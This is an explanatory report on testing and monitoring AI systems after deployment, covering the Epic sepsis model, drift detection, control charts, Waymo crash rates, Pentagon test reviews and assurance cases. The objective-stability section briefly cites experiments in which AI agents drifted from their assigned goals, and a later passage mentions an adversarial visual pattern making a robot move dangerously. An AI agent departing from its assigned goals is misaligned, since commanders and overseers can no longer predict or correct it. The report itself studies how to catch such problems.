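Once a system is in service, its operators can compare its answers with what happened next. Hospitals and driverless-car researchers have published some of the fullest comparisons. A widely used hospital alarm did much worse than its developer had reported, and one hospital switched it off during the pandemic. By contrast, the best-documented driverless fleet has kept a low crash rate while its software changed.

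### A sepsis alarm after release

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression formula with static coefficients, so the model was frozen.

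*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The alarm went off in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

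The drop reflects a difference in how the model was tested, not drift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that test by flagging patients whom clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. In testing terms, the model had passed verification against a poor specification and then failed validation. A monitor that looks for change would not have detected the problem, because the model was inadequate from its first day.

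Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external evaluations of the model in which AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems for *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The new version triggered the alerts while the old one scored the same patients in the background. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old, and the new one did better at every site. Since both versions scored the same patients in the same weeks, a change in the patients can't explain the difference.

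Even so, when hospitals set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of its alarms were false. The score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. The data begin when each site installed the new version and cover between two and eighteen months. The study reports no trend over time, so it provides little evidence of how that version's performance will change as it ages.

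### The same alarm in the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off the first version's alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the change in patients that came with COVID-19, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis while the model's coefficients stayed the same.

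Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared daily sepsis alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, 953 of 10,159 patients a day set off an alert, or 9%. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21%, so alerts had risen 43% while the number of patients had fallen 35%.

Cancelled operations explain part of this, because they kept healthier patients away. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come to 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The other 410 alerts a day came either from sicker patients or from a model that had become less accurate. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show which. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, and they may well be right, but the published counts alone don't prove it. Nurses' complaints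 about too many alerts prompted the shutdown.

Most causes of shift are more ordinary. Finlayson and colleagues list routine updates to records software that quietly redefine a variable, a new blood test that changes which results doctors can detect, and payment rules that raise the number of recorded sepsis diagnoses. These changes happen outside the model, so the people who make them may not think to tell the people who run it.

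### How models age

To see how common such losses are, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated deployments on old records. They took 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, and four standard kinds of model, from linear regression to a small neural network. For each of the 128 combinations they ran 20,000 trials. In each trial they chose a random date $t_0$, trained a model on the year before it, and measured the model's error again after a further time $\Delta t$:

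$$E_{rel} = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+\Delta t)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)} .$$

A value of 2 means that the mean squared error (MSE) has doubled since training. The researchers found degradation in 91% of the combinations, although they had excluded datasets with abrupt changes.

How accuracy changed over time depended heavily on the model. On the same weather data, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated suddenly, while a linear regression remained accurate throughout. Some models kept a low typical error while their worst errors grew, which would not show on a chart of the median error. Others got worse and then better again with the seasons, even where the quantity they predicted showed no seasonal pattern.

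A frozen model gives the same answer to the same input however old it is, so its expected error can rise only if the inputs, or their relation to the outcome, have changed. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that ageing is separate from drift in the data and is caused by the models. Their results do show that a change too slight to notice on a graph of the data can make one model much less accurate without harming another. The 91% comes from past data and fairly simple models that predict numbers, so it is not an estimate of how many deployed systems decay.

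The loss can also be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift in clinical medicine* covers a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. The study found that among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it had originally.

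### Comparing the inputs

Operators can look for a shift before they know whether any answer was wrong. They compare recent inputs with inputs from the period when they last tested the model. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, using a model that looks for 14 findings such as pneumonia. Their most sensitive method works in four steps:

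1. Draw a sample of old images and a sample of recent ones.
2. Use a neural network to reduce each image to 512 numbers, and combine these with the diagnostic model's 14 outputs.
3. Calculate how far the two samples differ.
4. Shuffle the images between the samples many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, raise an alarm.

The measure in the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy. With a kernel $k$ that scores how similar two images are, old images $x, x'$ and new images $y, y'$, it is

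$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y) .$$

If both samples come from the same population, images are on average as similar across the samples as within them, and the terms cancel.

During the first wave of COVID-19, the model's AUC, averaged over its findings, hardly moved. The comparison of images and outputs detected the change, but late. An average AUC can miss a shift because a fall on one finding has little effect on the average when the other 13 hold steady. AUC also depends only on how the model ranks patients, so if every score rose by the same amount, many more patients could cross the alarm threshold without changing the AUC.

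A flat AUC may also be correct, because inputs can shift without harming the model. An alarm from the input comparison is therefore a reason to label some fresh cases and measure the error, but not enough on its own to justify switching the model off.

The comparison needs a lot of data, and it detects some shifts more easily than others. Kore and colleagues simulated shifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample. Replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but with patients over 65 it took 30%. When they added men to a sample of only 500 images, the test never raised an alarm. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays. Comparing inputs also can't detect a change that affects only the right answer, as in the case of the captured trucks.

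Kore and colleagues also warn about how teams choose the cases they label. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. The model is wrong on 5% of the men and 20% of the women, so the measured error is 6.5%. If the mix reverses, the real error rises to 18.5%, but the hospital will still measure 6.5% if it keeps checking 90 men and 10 women.

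### Tracking errors with a control chart

The direct method is to label a random sample of cases and count the errors. Suppose a model had an error rate of $p_0 = 5\%$ when it was approved, and its users want to know if the rate has reached $p_1 = 8\%$. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The number of labelled cases they need is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.359+0.228}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 383 .$$

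The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. At ten labelled cases a day this takes 38 days, and the team should raise the alarm at 27 errors or more. The next table repeats the calculation for other rises, assuming the system handles 1,000 cases a day and the team labels ten of them.

| Error rises from 5% to | Labelled cases needed | Days | Extra errors in that time |
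|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,118 | 312 | 3,100 |
| 8% | 383 | 38 | 1,150 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 750 |
| 15% | 44 | 4 | 440 |

A small rise in the error rate causes more extra errors before anyone detects it than a large rise does. Halving the rise roughly quadruples the time to detection, so the total number of extra errors about doubles.

That calculation is for a single test on a planned date. A team that repeated it every day would soon get a false alarm, and a control chart avoids this by setting its limits for continuous use. In the simplest kind, the team plots the error rate of each batch of cases and acts when a point falls more than three standard deviations above the normal rate. For batches of 100 the limit is

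$$0.05 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{100}} = 11.5\% .$$

If the true rate rises to 8%, only about one batch in ten will cross it. A cumulative sum chart does better because it adds up weak evidence from case to case. Its running total $S$ starts at zero and changes with every labelled case:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} \ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470 & \text{if the answer was wrong}\\ \ln(0.92/0.95) = -0.032 & \text{if it was right.}\end{cases}$$

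The total tends to fall back to zero when the error rate is 5% and to climb when it is 8%. The team acts when the total crosses a chosen limit. The figures in the table are averages for ten labelled cases a day, and those for the cumulative charts are approximate.

| Chart | Time to detect a rise to 8% | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 100, limit 11.5% | 97 days | 6 years |
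| Cumulative sum, limit 3 | 28 days | 10 months |
| Cumulative sum, limit 5 | 53 days | 7 years |

When labels arrive slowly, a team can chart the model's outputs instead. The published sepsis counts can be used to test this retrospectively. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the weekly share of patients who set off an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%, so a control limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the second week after the first case, so a chart would have signalled about one to two weeks before Michigan paused the alerts. These counts are pooled from 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's counts would be noisier.

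### Retraining, and testing on old and new conditions

When a chart shows a real loss of performance, the usual response is to retrain the model. Vela and colleagues note that retraining requires a reliable trigger, a robust method and constant access to recent correct answers. They add that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining.

The main danger of retraining is that the model fits the new conditions but no longer fits the old ones. A model retrained on three summer months may do badly when winter returns. Vela and colleagues found higher seasonal peaks in error when they trained a network on three months of the weather data instead of a full year. However, a longer history also brings in data that is out of date.

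Developers guard against this with a regression test (unrelated to regression models), which reruns stored cases to check that an update has not broken what used to work. The team keeps labelled cases from the old conditions, adds labelled cases from the new ones, and withholds both sets from training. It then runs the old and new versions of the system on both sets and reports the results for each set separately, since an average over both could hide a loss on one.

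An update may have done harm even if tests show no clear deterioration. Suppose that on 1,000 old cases the new version gets 25 wrong that the old one got right, and 15 right that the old one got wrong. The error rate has risen by 1 point. Only these 40 cases add to the uncertainty, and the standard error is $\sqrt{40}/1000$, or about 0.6 points. The upper 95% limit on the rise is therefore about 2 points, so a team that can tolerate a rise of only 1 point needs to test more cases.

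After the regression test, the team can run the new version silently beside the old one, as the four health systems did in reverse. The National Academies committee describes a related practice in which some driverless cars record data mainly when the software and the human driver disagree. This is an efficient way to find cases for retraining, but it gives a poor estimate of the error rate because it leaves out the cases in which both were wrong in the same way.

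### Models that a supplier runs

Many organisations use language models that run on a supplier's computers. The supplier can replace the model without changing the product name, or keep the model and change the instructions, filters or processing around it. The supplier may regard these changes as declared updates, but a customer who is not told about them is in the same position as the operator of a system that learns in service.

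The customer can run a regression test on a schedule, such as asking the model the same 500 questions each week. Suppose the score falls from 82% to 78.4%. If the two tests had used different sets of 500 questions, a gap of that size could easily be chance. But if 30 answers to the same questions went from right to wrong and only 12 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 200 comparisons. The customer first has to repeat the test several times in one day to measure how much the model normally varies between runs.

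A fixed set of questions also helps locate the cause of drift. If the score on the fixed set falls, the model or its settings have changed. If errors rise on current work but not on the fixed set, the surroundings have probably changed. If an agent accumulates memory, the customer has to run the test on a copy that includes it.

### Driverless cars and the miles of old versions

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, offers its accumulated mileage as evidence of safety even though it updates the software. The largest peer-reviewed comparison, Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel and takes its human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's cars in the study had 85% fewer crashes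 with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in an independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The study compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the human rate, with 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200. Allowing only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count, the true reduction could be roughly 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

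The comparison is imperfect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars did not use freeways in that period and that they often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues that the cars should be compared with new cars that have modern driver-assistance systems. An insurance study made that comparison over 25.3 million miles and, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found that Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than those of all drivers and 90% lower than those of drivers in the newest cars. These results do not carry over to other companies. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other operator's mileage was available.

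Miles driven by old versions count towards the current one only if the updates have not made the car more dangerous, the old miles resemble the new ones in roads, weather and traffic, and the company has counted crashes in the same way throughout. In conservative Bayesian inference, $\phi$ is the belief that the first condition holds, and any doubt about it sharply reduces how much evidence the old miles provide. A move onto freeways breaks the second condition even if the software doesn't change.

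Waymo's record offers some support for the first condition. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 7.1 million miles. EVwire reports the company's own figure of 82% over more than 220 million miles to March 2026. The first 7.1 million miles are about 3% of that total, so the advantage has lasted through years of updates, although the cities and definitions differ somewhat. This is better evidence about how Waymo makes and checks updates than about any one version.

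A large fleet can also test each new version separately, at least for common crashes. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, which would result in about five police-reportable crashes at the rate IIHS measured. If the whole fleet ran a new version that doubled this rate, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase within about 7 million miles, or two weeks.

Harm from a software update is hardest to notice in crashes with serious injuries, because they are so rare. Waymo's figures imply about three in 220 million miles, where human drivers would have had 48. Detecting a doubling of Waymo's rate would take about 660 million miles, or three years at the present pace, and the software will change many times before then. Estimates for these crashes therefore have to include miles driven on older software, which are hardly needed for minor crashes. A system with a good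 average can also have particular faults. CBT News mentions a string of recalls and federal inquiries into specific incidents alongside the IIHS results.

### Outcomes that come late or never

All these methods count harm that has already happened. In the worked example, a system with 1,000 cases a day makes about 1,150 extra errors before the test is likely to reveal the rise. Labelling more cases shortens the delay, but correct answers are often slow to arrive. If a diagnosis takes 30 days to confirm, the delay grows from 38 days to 68. IIHS researchers had to read crash reports one by one to decide which were comparable, and the abstract of their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

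Operators sometimes never learn whether a system's output was correct. If a sepsis alarm prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient recovers, nobody finds out whether the alarm was right, because the model has changed the outcome its operators would have used to check it. In other uses, people examine only what the system flags. A crew that inspects every vehicle a detector marks as hostile will learn the detector's false-alarm rate but not its miss rate. To estimate the miss rate, the crew must also check a random sample of unmarked vehicles, which a busy unit will be reluctant to do.

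Military users face a harder problem because they can't sample wartime conditions in peacetime. Waymo's cars meet much the same traffic from month to month, so last month's crashes help predict this month's. A target detector may be used in exercises for ten years and then face camouflage, jamming and decoys that an enemy designed to defeat it. Its record in those exercises would be of little use in predicting its performance on the first day of the war. Exercises against a skilled opposing team reduce this problem, but they include only the tricks that the team thinks of.

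Monitoring also becomes harder in a conflict, when it is most needed. The National Academies committee warns that many commercial monitoring and retraining tools are built for a constant, fast data link, which forward units often won't have. Those units would have to label cases, retrain and retest in the field. Labels would be scarce, since someone would have to go and look at a destroyed vehicle to confirm what it was.

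## What reviews and audits of test organisations found

A forward unit that retrains and retests its own models needs trained people and a sound method, and would normally look to the military's test organisations for both. Between 2015 and 2026, expert panels, researchers and auditors examined whether American test organisations have the people and the method. The panels worked mostly from workshops, briefings and documents, so their findings are expert judgements about test practice rather than measurements of how well past tests predicted performance.

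### The first warnings

The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015) came from a working group of military laboratories and test centres. The group held workshops on what makes autonomous systems hard to test, and concluded that existing methods were insufficient by themselves. It named four difficulties:

- The number of possible states is too large to search.
- The surroundings are unpredictable and include people and machines that react to the system.
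- Interactions between systems can produce behaviour that nobody intended.
- Operators need grounds to trust a machine that nobody could test exhaustively.

Memory makes the first difficulty much worse. Suppose a system can meet ten kinds of situation. If its response depends only on the present one, ten tests cover them all, but if it depends on the last six, in order, there are a million sequences to test.

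The working group also listed gaps in practice, including requirements that nobody could verify and a lack of suitable test ranges and skills. Another gap was that approval often assumed a person would compensate when the software could not cope, as the safety pilots on the X-62A stood ready to do. That assumption fails when the aircraft is out of contact. The group wanted most testing done before a finished system reached the range. It also suggested that past performance could set a precedent for later approvals, as in case law, although such a precedent is of little use if the system has since been retrained.

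The Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, published its *Summer Study on Autonomy* in 2016. The Board heard briefings on military, commercial and foreign work, and finished gathering information in August 2015. It called existing test practice "relatively static" and judged the Defense Department's methods inadequate for software that learns and adapts.

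The Board gave two main reasons. Such software behaves differently as it takes in more data, so testers need to evaluate it repeatedly. There may also be no single correct answer to score it against, because the software may find a useful pattern that its testers had not thought of.

The Board proposed logistics as a place to try out new methods. Many delivery plans could fill an order for parts held at several depots, and they differ in packing, urgency and transport. A tester can't mark the software's plan against one right answer, but can measure whether it would fill the order, and an expert can readily judge the rest. Developers would release the core functions first, test each addition as they released it, and go back to the previous version if users found the new one unacceptable. The Board chose logistics because results there are easy to score, so success would not show that the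 approach works for choosing targets, where nobody may ever learn whether a choice was right.

Some of the Defense Science Board's other suggestions were closer to existing practice. On the Navy's Aegis combat system, a second processor can run new functions beside the working ones, so operators see their effect before relying on them. The board also proposed giving human teammates a record of a machine's training and experience, much as they can learn about a new colleague from a service history and rank. But a service history is informative because people know roughly how other people learn and forget, and nobody has similar knowledge of a neural network.

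### The Air Force in 2023

Seven years after the Board asked for new methods, a committee convened at the Air Force's request found few in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the Air Force's testing of AI as largely ad hoc, with procedures made up for each project. One speaker told the committee that "we are not classically trained to do this". This left the committee with little standard practice to evaluate. Its evidence came largely from presentations by test leaders, Pentagon officials and companies, and from a case study of Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme.

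The committee found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI. For an aircraft, developmental testing is complete before operational testing begins. But if crews report that a vehicle detector misses trucks in snow and its developers retrain it, developmental testers would want to check the new version's accuracy on stored images, while operational testers would want to see whether crews now find the trucks. Both tests are urgent, and both will be needed again after the next update, a cycle that does not easily fit the formal sequence.

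The National Academies committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that, for systems that affect safety or mission success, every substantive update needs an operational test before fielding. The test could be small, perhaps run in a digital twin. The committee expected the amount of testing to depend on the size of the change, with later versions usually needing less. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effects in a retrained network, although the committee's approach is sensible for conventional software. In the ImageNet experiment, copies of a network that differed only in their random seed had equal standard scores but performed differently on pixelated images.

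The committee held that the basic principles of systems engineering still apply to AI, and that the Air Force was no further behind than most government agencies. It expected the Air Force to catch up fairly quickly if its leaders made testing a priority. But it concluded that the Air Force would be unable to adopt AI successfully without significant improvements in testing.

### What continuous testing would add

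Congress had already ordered a broader study in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, which led to the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). A task force held eleven meetings and took evidence from test organisations, laboratories and industry. It recommended moving away from testing tied to the purchase of a system, towards continuous development and testing, and continuous assessment of what adversaries can do. The task force wanted testing to extend into training and operations because people learn much of what they know about a system's performance after formal testing ends.

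The task force looked at hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and AI, and found that test methods have to mature in parallel with all of them. Some of the difficulty of testing AI is therefore common to any new technology. But a laser changes little once it is built, so its testers can hope to settle on a method, as flight testers did.

Continuous testing also mainly sets when tests happen, and testers still have to work out what they can predict from each result. A team that flies ten missions without a failure on each weekly release will have flown 520 after a year, but only ten of those used the current version, so the 95% upper confidence limit on that version's failure rate is still 26%.

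### What 240 documented practices take for granted

The panels said that existing methods were inadequate but did not analyse which methods fail and why. Ulysse Richard and colleagues attempted that analysis in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026). They examine agents, which are software built around an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own tools and sources, and may keep a memory between sessions.

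The researchers collected 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. A practice counted if the document described a distinct test activity in enough detail to identify what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. The researchers then asked what each method assumes about the thing under test. They also interviewed a dozen specialists found through personal contacts.

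Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them. Four are the assumptions behind a flight-test clearance, and the others are about connected software and human supervision.

| Assumption | What testers take for granted |
|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class |
| Specifiable inputs | They know, when designing the test, what the system will receive |
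| Fixed connections | The tools and other systems it uses are settled before deployment |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process |
| Evidence currency | Results stay valid until someone declares a change |
| Objective stability | The goal used to judge behaviour stays the same |
| Composability | Parts tested alone are a good guide to the assembled system |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time and authority to step in |

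The researchers tested no systems. They mostly inferred how well each assumption holds by comparing how agents work with what the methods require, so the review can show that an assumption is doubtful but not how wrong a test result would be. Public documents also leave out classified programmes and the unwritten knowledge of experienced testers, either of which may already deal with some of the problems. The reasoning is still useful, though its points about repeatability, whether evidence stays current and whether objectives stay stable are most relevant to systems that learn in service.

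### Repeatability

Testers who repeat a trial 100 times usually treat the results as 100 independent draws from the same process. An agent can violate this assumption in two ways. The review treats them together, but they need different responses.

The first is that small early differences can make two runs diverge. In one of the review's scenarios, two military staffs give a planning system the same problem and receive different options, though neither has made a mistake. The results are more scattered, but the runs can still be independent, so more runs will narrow the estimate. The number needed may be large. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

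The second is memory carried from one run to the next. If an agent wrongly concludes in its first trial that a data source is unreliable, it may ignore that source in all the others. The trials then tend to succeed or fail together. For $n$ trials whose results have a standard deviation $\sigma$, and in which any two results have a correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho} .$$

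If an agent succeeds in 80% of 100 independent trials, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Even a correlation $\rho$ of 0.1 between trials raises it to 13 points. Running 10,000 trials would barely help, because the standard error can't fall below $\sigma\sqrt\rho$, which is 12.6 points here.

Testers can make trials independent again by wiping the agent's memory before each one. But if the agent keeps its memory in service, these trials only measure how it performs before it has built up any history. A better design would run many separate copies, each with its own accumulated history, and count each copy as one trial, though this takes far more time.

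### Evidence currency

Military testers, like those in civil aviation, keep their evidence current through configuration control, a record of which version of each component is in use. They retest when the record shows that a component has changed, and otherwise rely on the old evidence. But an AI agent's behaviour can change with its stored memory while the version number of the underlying model stays the same.

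The review illustrates this with a system that maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. The system combines radar, submarine sensors and allied reports, and selects which sources to consult. When the watch changes, the relieving officer receives an up-to-date picture that contains both observations and the system's earlier inferences, but doesn't mark which is which.

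Suppose that during the first watch the system infers from a vessel's slow, wandering course that it is a fishing boat. The next officer sees a fishing boat on the display and cannot tell that this was a guess. The system may also stop checking the vessel and direct its sensors elsewhere. By the third watch, it behaves differently from the system that passed its tests, which had no such memory. Because nobody has installed new software, the configuration records still match the tested system and no rule requires another test.

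Freezing the memory would keep the tested configuration, but the navy wanted the system because it remembers from one watch to the next. If the memory were added to the configuration record, the record would show a change every few minutes, and someone would still have to decide which changes mattered.

Most existing monitors would also miss the problem. Richard and colleagues point out that these monitors mainly track input data, model confidence or a delayed fall in performance. In this case, the radar returns could look unchanged.

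### Objective stability

An aircraft's required damping ratio stays at 0.30 whatever happens in flight. But an agent given a broad goal breaks it into smaller ones and reorders them as events unfold, so testers may not know which goal to judge it by at a given moment.

In another of the review's scenarios, a system that coordinates several levels of command changes their priorities unprompted. It may be responding to new intelligence, as its designers wanted, or it may have misread the commander's intent, and its orders can be identical in both cases. Some evidence supports this concern, though not from military use. The review cites experiments in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals under pressure or in long contexts. It found several proposed measures of such drift but no accepted one.

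Testers who control the scenario can use paired runs to help determine whether a new intelligence report caused an agent to change its priorities. They give the agent the report in half the runs and withhold it in the rest. If the agent changes its priorities about equally often in both, the report was not the reason. This method requires enough runs to distinguish the report's effect from ordinary variation, and it doesn't show whether the agent responded to the report sensibly. A commander in a real operation has only one run and can't withhold the report.

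### The case for fielding sooner

The Pentagon and its advisers have reasons not to wait until testers solve these problems. The Defense Science Board argued in 2016 that the department had to adopt autonomy faster because adversaries would exploit it too, and because it could keep people out of danger and speed up urgent decisions. The board also favoured giving users early versions, since their feedback improves both the system and the tests.

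The Department of Defense also pointed out in its 2015 strategy that conventional software has never been tested exhaustively, though people who object to fielding autonomous systems without such tests often assume it has. Engineers approve conventional software after a series of checks that raise their confidence in it. The department therefore wanted runtime guards to take over part of the burden of testing. It warned that vague and duplicated arguments about acceptable risk could create testing demands that no programme could sustain.

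Critics answer that the department already fields software faster than anyone can assess it. The 2015 strategy quotes an earlier Board report, which found that autonomous technologies then in the field had bypassed the formal test process because of the demands of recent wars. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight. Richard and colleagues worry that even if the Pentagon keeps this promise and completes every required test, it could still not know how the system will behave in use.

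The argument for early fielding is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are discovered quickly. A planner that packs pallets badly, for example, wastes some space, and someone notices the same day. The argument is much weaker for a system that proposes targets. In either case, early use supplies evidence only if somebody collects it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten AI projects. Officials from three of them did not know whether their systems would be monitored after deployment. The ten projects may not represent military AI as a whole, but those three could not count on the evidence that is supposed to justify early fielding.

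### Too few testers, or too few methods

Reviews often list shortages of people, money and knowledge together, although hiring can fix only some of them. But the National Academies committee separated them when it discussed the operational test office. It found that the office lacked the resources and expertise to carry out its AI plans across the department, and also that the necessary foundational knowledge did not exist. An official from the office told the committee that the office's proven test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equally proven replacements. He also asked how much testing is enough.

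Test organisations are short of staff. The 2016 study recommended higher pay, retention bonuses and exchanges with industry to attract and keep specialists, and the Defense Science Board still named a trained test workforce as a priority in 2024. With more people, a test organisation could use methods it already knows to label more images, fly more paired trials and detect a rise in errors sooner. The GAO's June 2026 report on the operational test office examined the office's staffing and its coverage of programmes. Such an audit can reveal programmes that get too little scrutiny, but a fully staffed office would still need a valid way to test a system whose memory keeps changing.

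Better tools can sometimes substitute for staff. On Project Maven, one company's evaluation system cut the time needed to assess a new model from months to hours. But the National Academies committee noted that such tools check a model's accuracy in isolation, and mostly for computer vision. They don't measure how well a crew performs with the model.

Hiring more testers would not by itself produce an accepted measure of goal drift, or a rule for how far old evidence applies after an agent's memory has changed, since those are research problems. The shortages of testers and methods still make each other worse, because test offices struggle to hire the specialists who could develop new methods.

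Some failures have neither cause. The National Academies committee found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had the authority to change how the whole department tests AI, and recommended appointing a senior official to do it. The three projects in the GAO's October report may also be examples. Control charts are an established and fairly cheap way to monitor the performance of a system whose errors are eventually discovered, but someone has to decide to use them and assign the work.

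## Assurance cases and rules for approving systems that change

A test office evaluating a learning system might have evidence from a test on stored images, a few flights, some simulation and a proof about a backup controller. An official must decide whether to field the system, and none of these settles the question by itself. An assurance case is a structured argument that links the evidence to a claim that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

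Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, suggest one top-level claim for all military AI: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. Most of them work in the Pentagon's AI office, and they want the assurance case to connect reviews that separate offices now do. In one of their scenarios, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Each group finds its part acceptable, and nobody notices that a deceptive pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

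### A small case for a target detector

Suppose a detector marks military vehicles in drone video for a human analyst, and its developers have frozen it. The claim is that the detector is acceptable for this job in daylight over desert. That claim is true only if five sub-claims are all true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding 90% of vehicles is enough for the job | Analysts succeeded in an exercise with a detector set to that rate | One exercise with few analysts |
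| 2. The detector finds at least 90% of vehicles in the test images | It found 1,880 of 2,000 (94%) | Real use may look different |
| 3. The test images match what the drone will see | A survey of local conditions, and flights in which the detector found 184 of 200 vehicles (92%) | The survey relies on judgement, and 200 vehicles are few |
| 4. Analysts reject most false alarms | They rejected 57 of 60 in the exercise | They knew that testers were watching |
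| 5. The drone carries the version that passed | The file's digital fingerprint matches | A match shows nothing about quality |

The flights alone can't establish a 90% detection rate, because 184 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of 88%. The image test is much more precise, with a lower 95% limit of 93%, but it is relevant only if the images resemble the view from the drone. The case therefore needs an argument for sub-claim 3. Planners listed the sun angles, haze, altitudes and terrain of the region, and the test images include every pair of these conditions. The flights sampled some of the same conditions with the real camera, and the flight score was within chance variation of the image score. The image score should therefore roughly carry over to flight.

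A reviewer can now challenge a particular step. The flights don't rule out a drop of five points from the image score, to 89%. The planners may also have left out a condition, such as dust on the lens. The Department of Defense concedes in its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems that metrics for comparing a dataset with the expected conditions of use are generally lacking, so expert judgement will probably have to suffice until later tests. It adds that if test data resemble the training data too closely, a good score may not apply to conditions outside the training data.

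When every sub-claim has to hold, the doubts add up. If $d_i$ is the probability that sub-claim $i$ is false, then

$$P(\text{at least one sub-claim is false}) \le d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + d_5 .$$

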